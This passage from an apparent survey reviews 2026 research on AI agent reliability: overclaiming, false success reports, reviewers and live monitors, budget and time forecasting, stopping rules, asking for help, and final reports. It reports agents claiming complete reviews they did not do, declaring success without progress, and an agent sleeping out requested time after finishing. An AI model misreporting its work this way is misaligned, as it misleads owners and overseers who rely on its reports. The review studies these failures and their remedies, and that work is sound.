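Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether agents overstate how much they have reviewed. They asked 12 recent models to review collections of files small enough to fit in their context windows. A file counted as covered if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. Even so, agents missed at least one file in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 53% of these incomplete runs the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 28% it didn't disclose the gap.

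Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that touched every file. Requiring the main agent to use subagents raised coverage, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

An agent could have caught this error by comparing the list of files with its own tool calls. The results don't show whether agents lost track of what they had read or had learned in training that reporting success earns a better score. Smyth and colleagues consider the second explanation possible. They made the tasks demanding because simpler collections didn't reliably produce false claims, so the 68% shouldn't be taken as a rate for ordinary work.

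Some agents report success before they have made any measurable progress. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested agents that act in a physical or simulated space. Across ten models, 65% to 88% of false reports of success came when the agent had made no such progress.

The newest models sometimes fail to recognise that they have finished. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* required agents handling telecom problems to label the stage of the task at the end of each message. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at least 87% of the time before acting and after completion, but at most 11.5% of the time in between. In most of their errors, they reported that they hadn't changed anything yet. GPT-6 Astra was right every time in the middle of a task but recognised a finished task only 48% of the time. (These figures ignore extra formatting around Astra's labels.) Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also least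 accurate at the end.

In many of these cases the customer hadn't yet confirmed that the problem was solved, so waiting may have been reasonable. But a harness that relied on Astra's labels could keep Astra working on a finished task, and Astra might then break something.

### How much the remedies help

| Remedy | Measure | Without | With | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among several runs with a specially trained reviewer | Terminal-Bench tasks solved | 81.8% | 90.2% | *Locating Hidden Failures* |
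| Choosing among several runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Terminal-Bench tasks solved | 81.8% | 84.3% | *Locating Hidden Failures* |
| Telling the reviewer to look for bugs | Failed repairs rated at least 70% likely to work | 72% | 45% | Kaddour and colleagues |
| Recalibrating GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates afterwards | Average calibration error | 0.42 | 0.01 | Kaddour and colleagues |
| Giving a live monitor the task's requirements | Lost runs flagged | 18% | 29% | *Failure as a Process* |

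The trained reviewer increased completed work the most, but only by choosing among finished runs. On Terminal-Bench it chose from about five runs per task, and the owner would have to pay for all of them. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, it raised the success rate only from 75.6% to 78.0%.

Catching a mistake while the agent is still working is harder. When the live monitor in *Failure as a Process* flagged a run as lost, it was right 82% of the time. But it caught fewer than a third of lost runs and flagged at most 9% of failures before recovery became impossible.

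General-purpose models are poor at reviewing long runs. *Locating Hidden Failures* tested six of them on finding the first mistake in failed runs, and none found the exact step in more than a third of the software or computer-use runs. The models also made different kinds of errors when judging whether a run had failed at all. GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the failed software runs, but about two in five of the runs it flagged had not failed. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 32% of the failed ones.

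Confident language can also mislead a reviewer. Advani tested five models as judges of customer-service runs, and none exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 at separating false successes from real ones, even when given the full task specification. The models tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks not used to train it.

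Training can make a much smaller model better at this job. The trained reviewer, called Scout, has only four billion parameters. Most steps in a run are correct, so a reviewer that approved everything could look accurate without finding any mistakes. For failed runs, Scout's training therefore used a step score that multiplies two rates:

$$R_{\text{step}} = R_{\text{correct}} \times R_{\text{incorrect}}$$

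The larger part of Scout's reward was the product of two rates: the share of correct steps it labeled correct and the share of incorrect steps it labeled incorrect. Approving every step therefore gives 1 × 0 = 0, whereas averaging the two rates would give 0.5. A smaller part of the reward depended on whether Scout judged the whole run correctly.

Recalibration takes fewer resources than training and needs only a record of past estimates and results. If an agent's results were correct 40% of the time when it estimated 90%, the owner treats its next 90% estimate as 40%. This corrects the estimates on average, so the owner can predict roughly how many results will be wrong. But it normally keeps the estimates in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change and the owner can't identify the wrong results any better than before.

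Asking the reviewer to look for bugs may also improve the order. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, it raised Claude's AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64 and Gemini's from 0.51 to 0.57, though neither gain was statistically significant. GPT's didn't improve. Looking for bugs more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52.

There is less evidence about training the working agent to judge itself. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI responded to false claims by its o3 model by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The three GPT-5.6 models that Smyth and colleagues tested were released after that work, but still claimed a complete review in 48% of their incomplete runs. We can't tell how much the training helped without comparing the same models with and without it.

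Checking the real state of the work can reveal facts that the agent's account leaves out. Wang and colleagues judged that rechecking the agent's beliefs against the environment could have caught the error in 43% of their failed runs, and that an independent judge reading the evidence the agent hadn't used could have caught it in 74%. They based these estimates on records of the runs and didn't test either remedy by rerunning the agents.

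The evidence for an explicit check after each action also comes from comparing runs, such as the 92% and 37% in *Failure as a Process*, not from an experiment that added checks to the same agent. These checks take time and tokens, but an agent can limit them to actions that change something outside itself. In the Alex Turner run, checking who had received the message would have exposed the mistake before the long wait began.

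## Managing tokens, money and time

The agent moving the furniture firm's website can't check everything before Monday, because checking takes time and money that the move also needs. Managing a budget means estimating how much the work will need, dividing what is available among the parts of the job, and stopping when more spending isn't worthwhile. An agent may do one of these well and another badly. For example, it could correctly estimate that payments will take six hours to fix, but divide its time badly by spending Sunday morning on the photographs.

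*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes internal budgets, mainly the tokens the model uses, from external ones, such as the money and time its actions use. A harness can count tokens exactly and end a run at a limit, but an agent can commit money or time long before the spending shows up, for example by buying a year of hosting. External budgets also affect one another. In a business simulation like Vending-Bench, buying more stock may raise sales later but leaves less cash for this week's fees.

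### When to stop

An agent should continue while the expected benefit of finishing exceeds the expected cost of the remaining work:

$$p \times V > C$$

Here *p* is the chance of success if the agent continues, *V* is the value of the finished work and *C* is the expected remaining cost. If repairing the shop's payments is worth $50 to the owner and is expected to cost another $10, the agent should continue only if its chance of success is above 20%.

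Suppose an agent would spend $10 to continue a repair that is worth $50 if it succeeds. If the agent estimates its chance of success at 70%, it expects to gain $25 (0.7 × $50 − $10). If the true chance is 10%, it loses $5 on average. Underestimating the cost can also lead an agent to continue at a loss. If the repair actually costs $30, continuing is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 60%, so an agent with a 50% chance should stop.

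Money already spent doesn't appear in the rule. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) derives a similar rule for agents that acquire tools one at a time, and shows that past costs cancel because they are the same whether the agent stops or continues. But an overconfident agent can apply the rule correctly at every decision and still overspend. Suppose a repair is worth $50 and each $10 attempt has a 10% chance of success, but the agent always estimates 70%. It will keep trying until it succeeds, which takes ten attempts and $100 on average. Each failure is evidence that 70% is too high, and a fixed spending limit protects the owner if the agent ignores that evidence.

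Stopping can also have value. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) has a model give up when the expected value of continuing falls below a set reward for abstaining. On Sunday afternoon, the agent could point the domain back at the old server, which might be worth $15 to the owner. If a failed repair would leave no time to do that, the repair is worth trying only if it has at least a 50% chance of success. If the agent could still switch back afterwards, a 29% chance is enough.

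The simple rule can also stop an agent too soon, because another step may provide information. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) compares this to a stock option, which has value even when nobody expects the share price to rise. At a 15% chance of success, the $10 repair loses $2.50 on average. But if a $1 test payment would reliably show whether the repair can work, the agent pays the $10 only in the 15% of cases where it will succeed, for an average gain of $5 after the cost of the test.

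### Estimating the cost before a run

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to predict their own token use on 500 software repairs. Before predicting, the models could inspect the code and run commands, but not attempt the repair. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, and every model tended to underestimate. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens on the prediction as on the repair, while GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many on the prediction as on the repair.

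No estimate could have been exact, because the same model's usage varies between attempts at the same repair. Each model attempted every repair four times, and the most expensive attempt typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. The largest difference was thirtyfold.

The way harnesses feed text to a model makes tokens especially hard to predict. In these runs, the harness sent the whole record to the model again at every round. If each round adds *k* tokens, the number of tokens the model reads over *n* rounds is

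$$\text{tokens read} = k\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

If each round adds 1,000 tokens and the model rereads everything so far, it reads about 5 million tokens in 100 rounds and 20 million in 200. An agent that expects half as many rounds as it needs will therefore underestimate its reading by about three quarters. Providers charge much less for text that a model has recently read, but this repeated text was still the largest part of the bill in Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs.

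A person's estimate of how hard a task is helps only slightly in predicting how many tokens an agent will use. Of the repairs that experts expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average repair expected to take over an hour. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that a cheap probe can predict the cost of a new coding task, and that a more careful specification can substantially cut the cost of some tasks.

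Expensive attempts weren't much more successful than cheap ones. When Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four attempts by cost, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive attempts, the models more often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly.

Models also generally used more tokens on the 100 repairs that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2. Some increase is reasonable on harder tasks, but both models attempted the same repairs, and Kimi-K2's larger increase didn't help it solve any of the 100. Bai and colleagues suggest that models lack a reliable way to detect a task they can't solve.

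### Updating the estimate during a run

An agent that has finished half a job should know more about its cost than it did at the start. Lin and colleagues tested this in June 2026 with GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 235B, all using little or no reasoning. The models worked in four environments:

- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, where a wrong push can be impossible to undo.
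- Search-R1, questions whose answers combine facts from several searches.
- SWE-bench, repairs to real software.
- Warehouse, a simulated electronics distributor with limits on time, storage space and spending.

The first three had limits on tokens. Warehouse has no natural pass or fail, so the researchers gave each finished run a cash target and a set of limits, chosen so that half the runs met them.

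Each model first worked through the tasks without any limit. The researchers then replayed the start of each run, up to a given turn, and told the same model how much it had used so far. The model had to forecast a range for how much more it would need or answer "impossible". They repeated this at successive turns, but only at a sample of turns for the long SWE-bench runs.

For runs that succeeded, they scored each forecast by

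$$S = \begin{cases} \max\left(0,\ 1 - \dfrac{H-L}{R}\right) & \text{if } L \le R \le H \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *L* and *H* are the ends of the forecast range and *R* is the true remaining cost. An answer of "impossible" also scores zero. If the run really needs another 1,000 tokens, a forecast of 900 to 1,200 scores 0.7. A forecast of 500 to 1,500 is correct but too wide to score anything. A forecast of 1,010 to 1,020 also scores zero, although it misses by only 1%.

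In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated the resources needed more often than they overestimated them. The share of forecast ranges that contained the actual amount varied from 0% for Qwen on Search-R1 to 50% for Gemini on Warehouse. On Warehouse, projecting the average amount used per turn forward was often as accurate as the models' forecasts of spending, though the models usually did better on storage space.

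The models also predicted failure late. In runs that went on to fail, they still rated success as possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their forecasts changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Some of the earlier forecasts may have been reasonable, since a run with a good chance of success can still fail. The consistent underestimates of cost are better evidence of optimism.

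### Stopping when the agent says "impossible"

Even late warnings can save money. Lin and colleagues calculated that, depending on the model, having the harness end each run at the first "impossible" warning would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings varied widely between environments.

| Environment | Average turns per run | Success rate | Tokens saved on failed runs |
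|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 1.8 to 9.9 | 35% to 76% | 0% to 19% |
| Sokoban | 5.0 to 10.8 | 7% to 56% | 11% to 48% |
| SWE-bench | 12 to 63 | 33% to 72% | 7% to 51% |
| Warehouse | 12 | none | 42% to 91% |

Warehouse contributes the largest savings, but half of its cases were unreachable by design. It also had most of the false alarms. GPT-5.2 Instant wrongly answered "impossible" 176 times there. Each run supplied about ten forecasts, so these errors would have made the harness stop at least 18 of the 64 reachable cases. On SWE-bench, which is closer to the work people delegate, no model wrongly gave up on a successful run in its 512 forecasts, although the savings depended heavily on the model.

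Whether early stopping is worthwhile depends on the value of the task. If a run costs $10 and half of all runs fail, halving the cost of the failures saves an average of $2.50 per run. Losing three percentage points of success costs an average of $1.50 per run when a success is worth $50, but $3 when it is worth $100. Early stopping is therefore worthwhile for the less valuable task but not for the more valuable one. The published savings don't subtract the tokens needed to ask for a forecast at every turn.

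### Training a model to forecast

Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on partial Sokoban runs labelled with their true outcomes. Its accuracy at judging whether success was still possible rose from 25.5% to about 90%. They infer that the model already had the ability and mainly needed to learn the answer format. But the training could also have taught it something new about these puzzles.

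Forecasting the cost was harder. Before training, the model's predicted ranges contained the true cost for 10.5% of the runs that could still succeed. After training on examples and then by reinforcement learning, one version reached 47%, and the midpoint of its range was typically off by 28%. That figure is the highest only for Sokoban with fairly narrow ranges, although the paper presents it as the most this training achieved. Training on ranges 1,000 tokens either side of the true cost produced predictions that contained it more than 90% of the time, but their midpoints were typically off by about 170% or more. The same method reached 57% on Search-R1 and 79% for spending on Warehouse.

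Reinforcement learning without the examples failed because the model learned to answer "impossible" every time, which was right for half the test cases. Training also did little on SWE-bench, where the model judged only 29% of cases correctly and none of its ranges contained the true cost. Models trained on one task kept only 17% to 36% of their trained score on another. A developer would probably need training examples from the kind of work the agent will do.

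### Is budget awareness separate from task skill?

Lin and colleagues conclude that budget awareness is a distinct capability, because it correlates only weakly with task success (about 0.35). But the paper gives this figure for three different comparisons. The introduction compares task success with the share of ranges that contain the true cost, and a later passage compares task success with judging whether the task is still possible. A third passage compares the two forecasting measures with each other, which is not evidence about task skill. The paper also refers to 20 combinations of model and environment, but Warehouse has no success rate, so only 15 can be used to compare budget awareness with task success.

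In the paper's main results, success across those 15 combinations correlates at 0.45 with judging whether the task is possible and at 0.44 with giving ranges that contain the true cost. The two forecasting measures correlate with each other at 0.35. With so few points, the 0.45 figure is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.8.

Combining the environments also hides part of the relationship, because an environment can have a high success rate and costs that are hard to forecast. When each model is compared only with the others in the same environment, both correlations with success rise to just over 0.7. Much of this correlation comes from Qwen3 235B, which had the lowest success rate in all three environments and was also the worst at judging whether a task was possible. Without Qwen, the correlations fall to about 0.3 and 0.4, and four models are too few to show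 how these skills are related among stronger models.

In some comparisons, the model that does better on the task is worse at predicting its cost. On Search-R1, Opus answered 76% of questions correctly and Sonnet 71%, but Sonnet's predicted ranges contained the true cost 37% of the time, compared with 23% for Opus. However, both models averaged fewer than two turns per question, so there was little to learn between the start and end of a run.

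The forecasts also had no effect on the work, because the researchers collected them by replaying finished runs. Making forecasts during a run would have used tokens and changed its cost. The results therefore measure whether a model can estimate a budget, but not whether an agent that knew it was running short would choose a cheaper method, drop an optional check or ask for more money.

### What a larger allowance buys

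An owner might prefer to give the agent a larger budget than it should need. In *DeskCraft*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps with tasks in desktop software, such as editing a video or building a 3D scene. They let the model Kimi-K2.6 take up to 300 steps per task and recorded when each successful run finished.

| Steps | Tasks completed successfully by then |
|---|---|
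| 25 | 17.0% |
| 100 | 34.3% |
| 150 | 34.9% |
| 181 | 35.7% |
| 300 | 35.7% |

The success rate was 17% with a limit of 25 steps and twice that with 100, but raising the limit to 300 added only 1.4 percentage points. (The paper also mentions 13 extra successes after step 100, which is too many for a rise that small.) The percentages come from a single set of runs, cut off at different points, so an agent that knew it had only 25 steps might have worked faster and succeeded more often.

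Starting a task again helped more than continuing the same attempt. On a subset of the standard tasks, Kimi-K2.6 solved 28.7% on the first attempt and 45.6% at least once in six attempts. If a good checker can identify a successful attempt, three 100-step attempts are probably a better use of 300 steps than one long attempt.

Extra time has a similar effect. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to work on the same task for different periods, the longest typically 16 times the shortest. Scores for the longest and shortest periods were the same on nearly two thirds of tasks, and higher with more time on about a quarter. Some gains were large. On one computer task, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

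### Showing agents what is left

Some agents stop well before they reach their limit. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, found that web research agents often quit because they thought they had a good enough answer or were stuck, without considering how many searches they had left. The researchers added a notice after every tool result showing how many calls to each tool the agent had used and how many remained. They also gave the agent brief advice at the start on how to search with a large or small budget.

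The notice raised average accuracy for all three models on all three sets of research questions, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. Several of these gains are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, but all nine are positive. The notice also changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's spending on BrowseComp, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts.

| Remaining budget shown | Calls allowed per tool | Accuracy | Average searches | Cost per question |
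|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2¢ |
| No | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0¢ |
| No | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9¢ |
| Yes | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8¢ |

With the notice, the agent matched its earlier accuracy on a tenth of the allowance. This cut the cost by only about 31%, because the agent with 100 searches had used just 14. With ten calls allowed, the notice led the agent to spend slightly more, apparently to better effect.

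All three models date from 2025, and newer agents may manage their searches better without help. But the notice adds almost no overhead, and a harness can easily show money spent and time elapsed in the same way. After each action, the website agent could see that it has spent $14 of its $40 and that the shop has been closed for three hours.

### Dividing a budget among subtasks

An agent should spend its next hour or dollar where it adds most to the chance of finishing the whole job. Suppose that on Sunday the agent has a 60% chance of getting payments to work and a 97% chance of getting the photographs right. If the owner needs both and the two are independent, the chance of success is 58%. Spending an hour to raise the chance for the photographs to 99% would increase the chance of success to 59%, while spending it to raise the chance for payments to 80% would increase it to 78%. An agent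 that divided its time equally among subtasks would waste much of it.

Completing most of the parts of a task may be worth nothing. *Scores Are Not Decisions* makes this point about tasks that need a particular set of tools, where acquiring one more tool has value only if it completes the set. An agent that considers one purchase at a time could therefore give up too early. For example, a new $5 security certificate achieves nothing by itself, but spending another $5 to connect the payment company might then reopen a shop worth $50. The agent has to compare the total cost of both steps with their combined benefit.

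Liu and colleagues built BATS, a system that plans how to research a question and adjusts the plan to the remaining budget. It first separates clues that can suggest possible answers from clues useful mainly for checking them. For a question about a novelist who was born in a port and trained as a dentist, searching for novelists who trained as dentists produces a list of candidates, and the birthplace helps to choose among them. An agent that searches for the wrong clue first can use up its budget before it has any candidates.

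BATS keeps a branching plan that records which steps succeeded, failed or remain partly done, so that the agent doesn't repeat searches. When the agent proposes an answer, BATS checks it against each clue. Based on the result and the remaining budget, it accepts the answer, continues the same line of inquiry or switches to another.

With up to 100 calls to each tool, BATS raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on BrowseComp from 12.6% to 24.6%. About half of the gain came from using the remaining budget to make new attempts after BATS had accepted an answer. When it stopped at the first accepted answer, accuracy was 18.7%. Removing planning from this version lowered accuracy to 17.0%, and removing the checks lowered it to 15.4%. On a similar set of Chinese questions, planning mattered more than checking.

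These comparisons don't isolate the effect of dividing the budget, because the plan also gives the agent a record of its work. A direct test would keep the agent and plan the same and vary only how much the agent could spend on each part.

### A sense of time

Time is harder for a model to track than tokens or tool calls. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, points out that a model's training data includes a great deal about how long people take to do things, but the model can't observe its own speed, which depends on the hardware and the load on the provider's servers. In tests on 68 short tasks, GPT-5's estimates were typically six times the actual duration and GPT-4o's nearly four times. After tasks that had run for ten minutes, GPT-4o estimated that they had taken 30 seconds.

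Newer agents often check the time when they have access to a clock. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026), users returned to a conversation after a break and made requests that depended on the date. Four agents that exposed their reasoning checked a clock in 93.5% of cases when the message gave no date, and in 17.9% when it gave one. A fifth agent, which did not expose its reasoning, almost never checked.

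Checking the time once is easier for an agent than keeping to a schedule. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested three recent models on 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, including software work, office tasks and research. They added an instruction to work for the whole of a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours, and timed the agents from outside. In separate tests, the agents forecast how long a task would take or estimated afterwards how long it had taken.

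| Measure | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Typical miss from the requested time | 2.9-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long | 1.9-fold | 5.0-fold | 12.1-fold |
| Typical miss when forecasting a task's duration | 2.6-fold | 3.8-fold | 2.9-fold |
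| Typical miss afterwards, with time information removed | about 2.6-fold | 5.4-fold | about 2.6-fold |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of how long it was asked to work. It ran over when asked for a short time and stopped early when asked for a long one, though it came closer to the requested times on open-ended work such as improving an algorithm. Astra kept closer to the requested times than Fable even when the researchers swapped the two models' harnesses, so the difference came mainly from the models.

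An agent can also fill the time without working. The researchers classified how Astra spent 49 on-time runs on tasks that required tools. In 11, it was still changing the result or waiting for a necessary process near the end. In 24, it was rechecking earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. In the other 14, it appeared to finish and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up. An owner who asks for three hours of testing should therefore also ask for a record of the tests.

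An agent can keep to a given time without being able to predict how long a task will take. Astra came closest to the requested durations, but its forecasts were typically off by a factor of almost three, slightly worse than Fable's. After a task, agents could estimate closely how long it had taken if they could see timestamps and the durations of their tool calls. Sol's estimates were typically off by only 7% with this information, but by a factor of more than five when the researchers removed it. Compaction could accidentally remove it too, if the summary leaves out the times.

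The three models' forecasts of their own running time were mostly too high, whereas Bai's and Lin's groups found that models' forecasts of tokens were mostly too low. The studies' different models and tasks might explain this contrast, but the two errors may also have different causes. Models probably base their time estimates partly on how long people take, and their token estimates may not account for how often the harness makes them reread the same text. The errors also have opposite effects on the decision to stop. An agent that underestimates tokens will continue a repair that costs more than it is worth. An agent that expects a ten-minute repair to take an hour may point the domain back at the old server even though it still has time to get the shop working.

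## Asking for help and reporting back

An agent with plenty of time and money left can still do the wrong work because nobody told it something it needed to know. Suppose the furniture firm's old server holds two tables of delivery charges. The newer one was for a price rise that the owner later cancelled, but the server has no record of the cancellation. However skilled the agent is with servers, it can't work out which table to use, so it has to ask.

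*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorts missing information into four kinds: what the result should be, which rules apply, which data or tools to use, and background knowledge that the person takes for granted. Other choices belong to the person even when the agent could guess what they would choose. For example, the owner might be happy to cancel the old hosting contract, but the agent still needs their permission to do it.

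### When a question is worth asking

A question takes up the person's attention and may hold up the work until a reply comes. Pu and colleagues add that too many questions erode trust. If an answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when

$$q \times L > c$$

where *q* is the chance that its guess is wrong, *L* is what a wrong guess would cost and *c* is the cost of asking. Suppose the agent is 80% sure that the newer table is right, and a question costs $5 of the owner's time. If the owner would spot a mistake while testing the shop on Saturday, correcting it might cost $10. The expected loss is then $2, so the agent should guess. If customers would find the mistake after the launch, refunds might cost $200. The expected loss is then $40, and the question would be worthwhile even if the agent were 97% sure.

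Overconfident agents underestimate *q*, so they will ask too rarely even if they follow this rule. An agent can lower *c* by putting several questions in one message and working on something else until the reply comes.

A wrong guess usually does more harm the longer the agent builds on it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) removed information from 84 tasks and supplied it at set points during the work. On tool-use tasks of 6 to 20 actions, agents solved 80% at least once in three runs with full instructions, but only 40% when details of the goal were missing. The share solved rose to 78% when the details were supplied at the first or second action, and to 50% when they were supplied 30% of the way through. Details supplied 70% of the way through no longer helped. Supplying missing details about data sources still helped somewhat until about halfway, perhaps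 because agents could find part of that information themselves.

The paper concludes that details of the goal lose nearly all their value if they are supplied after the first tenth of a run, but its results for software repair don't fit this. On those tasks, supplying the details 90% of the way through still gave 71% success, compared with 46% without them. On a third set of tasks, success rates were too low to show a clear effect of timing.

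### How agents handle missing information

Pu and colleagues took tasks that agents could usually solve, removed one or two pieces of information from the instructions, and gave some agents a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The table shows the share of tasks that agents solved at least once in three runs.

| Tasks | Model | Full instructions | Information removed | Removed, but agent can ask | Runs with a question |
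|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| Tool use | GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Tool use | Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |
| Software repair | GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| Software repair | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
| Software repair | Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% |

In software repair, agents sometimes had good reason not to ask questions, because they could reliably work out what was missing in 35 of the 100 altered tasks. GPT-5.2 gained the most there, but a model acting as judge found that it asked too many questions in 38% of the runs in which it asked any. Vague wording could cause more trouble than a plain omission, because agents given a phrase such as "the file" often assumed they knew which file it meant.

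How often agents ask for help also depends on what they are told about the user's time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 124 questions across 300 runs when the instructions described the user as a busy executive, compared with 266 when they described the user as sitting beside it. Access to the busy user raised its average score for partial progress by 17 points, compared with 26 points for the user sitting beside it.

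In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), the instructions for each of 300 software and database tasks had three to five gaps from the start. An agent would notice most of these gaps only after it had begun exploring. Given only the task description, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 11% of the gaps in the database tasks. When it could also explore the database, it asked about 61%. An agent therefore can't ask about every gap at the start, but it can explore before it commits to an approach.

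A simulated person answered only questions aimed at a real gap. The researchers scored the questions by combining precision *P*, the share of questions aimed at a real gap, with recall *R*, the share of gaps resolved:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If an agent asks 50 questions, and four of them are relevant and resolve four of the five gaps, its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%. Its score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 14.5%.

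On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex asked about equally relevant questions, with precision of 54% and 55%, but Opus resolved 61% of the gaps in the information it was given and Codex resolved 14%. With full information, Opus solved 91% of the tasks at least once in three runs, compared with 39% when it had to decide what to ask. Codex's rate fell from 86% to 5%.

Missing even a few gaps lowers success rates so much because the agent must resolve every gap in a task. If Opus had an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it would resolve all four in 14% of runs. Its chance of doing so at least once in three runs would be about 36%, close to the 39% it achieved. The same calculation gives almost zero for Codex, so some gaps must be much easier to notice than others.

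Newer models do far better. By early December, Muse Wonder 1.0 had solved 80% of all tasks on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard and Claude Fable 5.2 had solved 77%, whereas the best result in April was 24%. GPT-6 Astra scored 65%, and Gemini 4 Carbon, which led Vending-Bench 2 in November, scored 50%. Some of the rise since April didn't come from better models, because Opus 4.6, which scored the 24%, now scores 38%. Models also still get three attempts at each task.

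### Harnesses and interruptions

The leaderboard's harness tells the agent that a knowledgeable person is available. Everyday coding products may do less to encourage agents to ask for help. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested such products on HiL-Bench tasks with their default settings. Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 7% and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 solved 3%, compared with 40% and 42% for the same models on the leaderboard. The comparison is rough, but the researchers found that some products strongly discourage or prevent questions once the agent has started making changes.

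Stronger instructions and an extra tool for asking raised Codex to 53% and Claude Code to only 15%. Codex improved most when told that it must ask or fail. Claude Code improved more when the instructions forbade it to infer answers from existing code. That rule suits a test in which the code never contains the answer, but in ordinary work it could lead to many needless questions.

*DeskCraft*'s 152 interactive tasks also test what agents do when the person speaks first. A simulated user may answer a question, interrupt after a set number of steps, or ask for changes once the agent says it has finished. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 completed 27.6% of these tasks, compared with 31.6% of the standard tasks, and Kimi-K2.6 completed 25.7%, compared with 33.8%. The interaction may not be the reason for the lower scores, because the researchers built the interactive tasks only from the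 two harder levels of standard task.

Both models did best when the user gave a specific correction, less well when an interruption required them to change a plan partway through, and worst when they had to ask for missing information. They rarely asked, and usually continued with their first guess. The user's messages followed a script, so real people's changes of mind could be harder to handle.

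### Questions and interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used its models in late 2025 and early 2026, including 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code. As tasks got more complex, Claude asked questions more often and people interrupted it more often, but questions increased faster. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked questions more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks and, according to Anthropic's summary, more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

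| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
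| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Users' most common reason for interrupting Claude suggests that it often lacked something it could have asked for. The study counts the questions Claude asked but not those it should have asked but didn't, so its findings don't contradict Claude Code's poor results in *HiL-Dynamics*. Anthropic also warns that some questions may have been unnecessary and that features such as a planning mode may have prompted others. Claude itself classified the sessions, nearly all of which involved software.

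As people gained experience with Claude, they more often let it act without approving each step, but they also interrupted it more often. Newer users let it act this way in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users, where a turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops. Someone who approves each action has less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also have been giving Claude harder work, which would lead to more interruptions however they supervised it.

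Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. The company believes its models could already work more independently than people let them. Fewer interventions alone are weak evidence for this, because they could also mean that people were checking less.

### Handing a task back

Sometimes the owner can't remove the obstacle either, for example when only the former employee who registered the domain can release it. The agent then has to hand that part of the job back, leave the site working on the old server, and tell the owner what it has finished, what is blocking the rest and whom to contact.

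Admissions of failure seem to be more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build and improve other agents, compared the coding agents' final reports with the records of their work. Nine reports contradicted the records, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion contradicted the records. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the owner should spend more time checking claims of success than admissions of failure.

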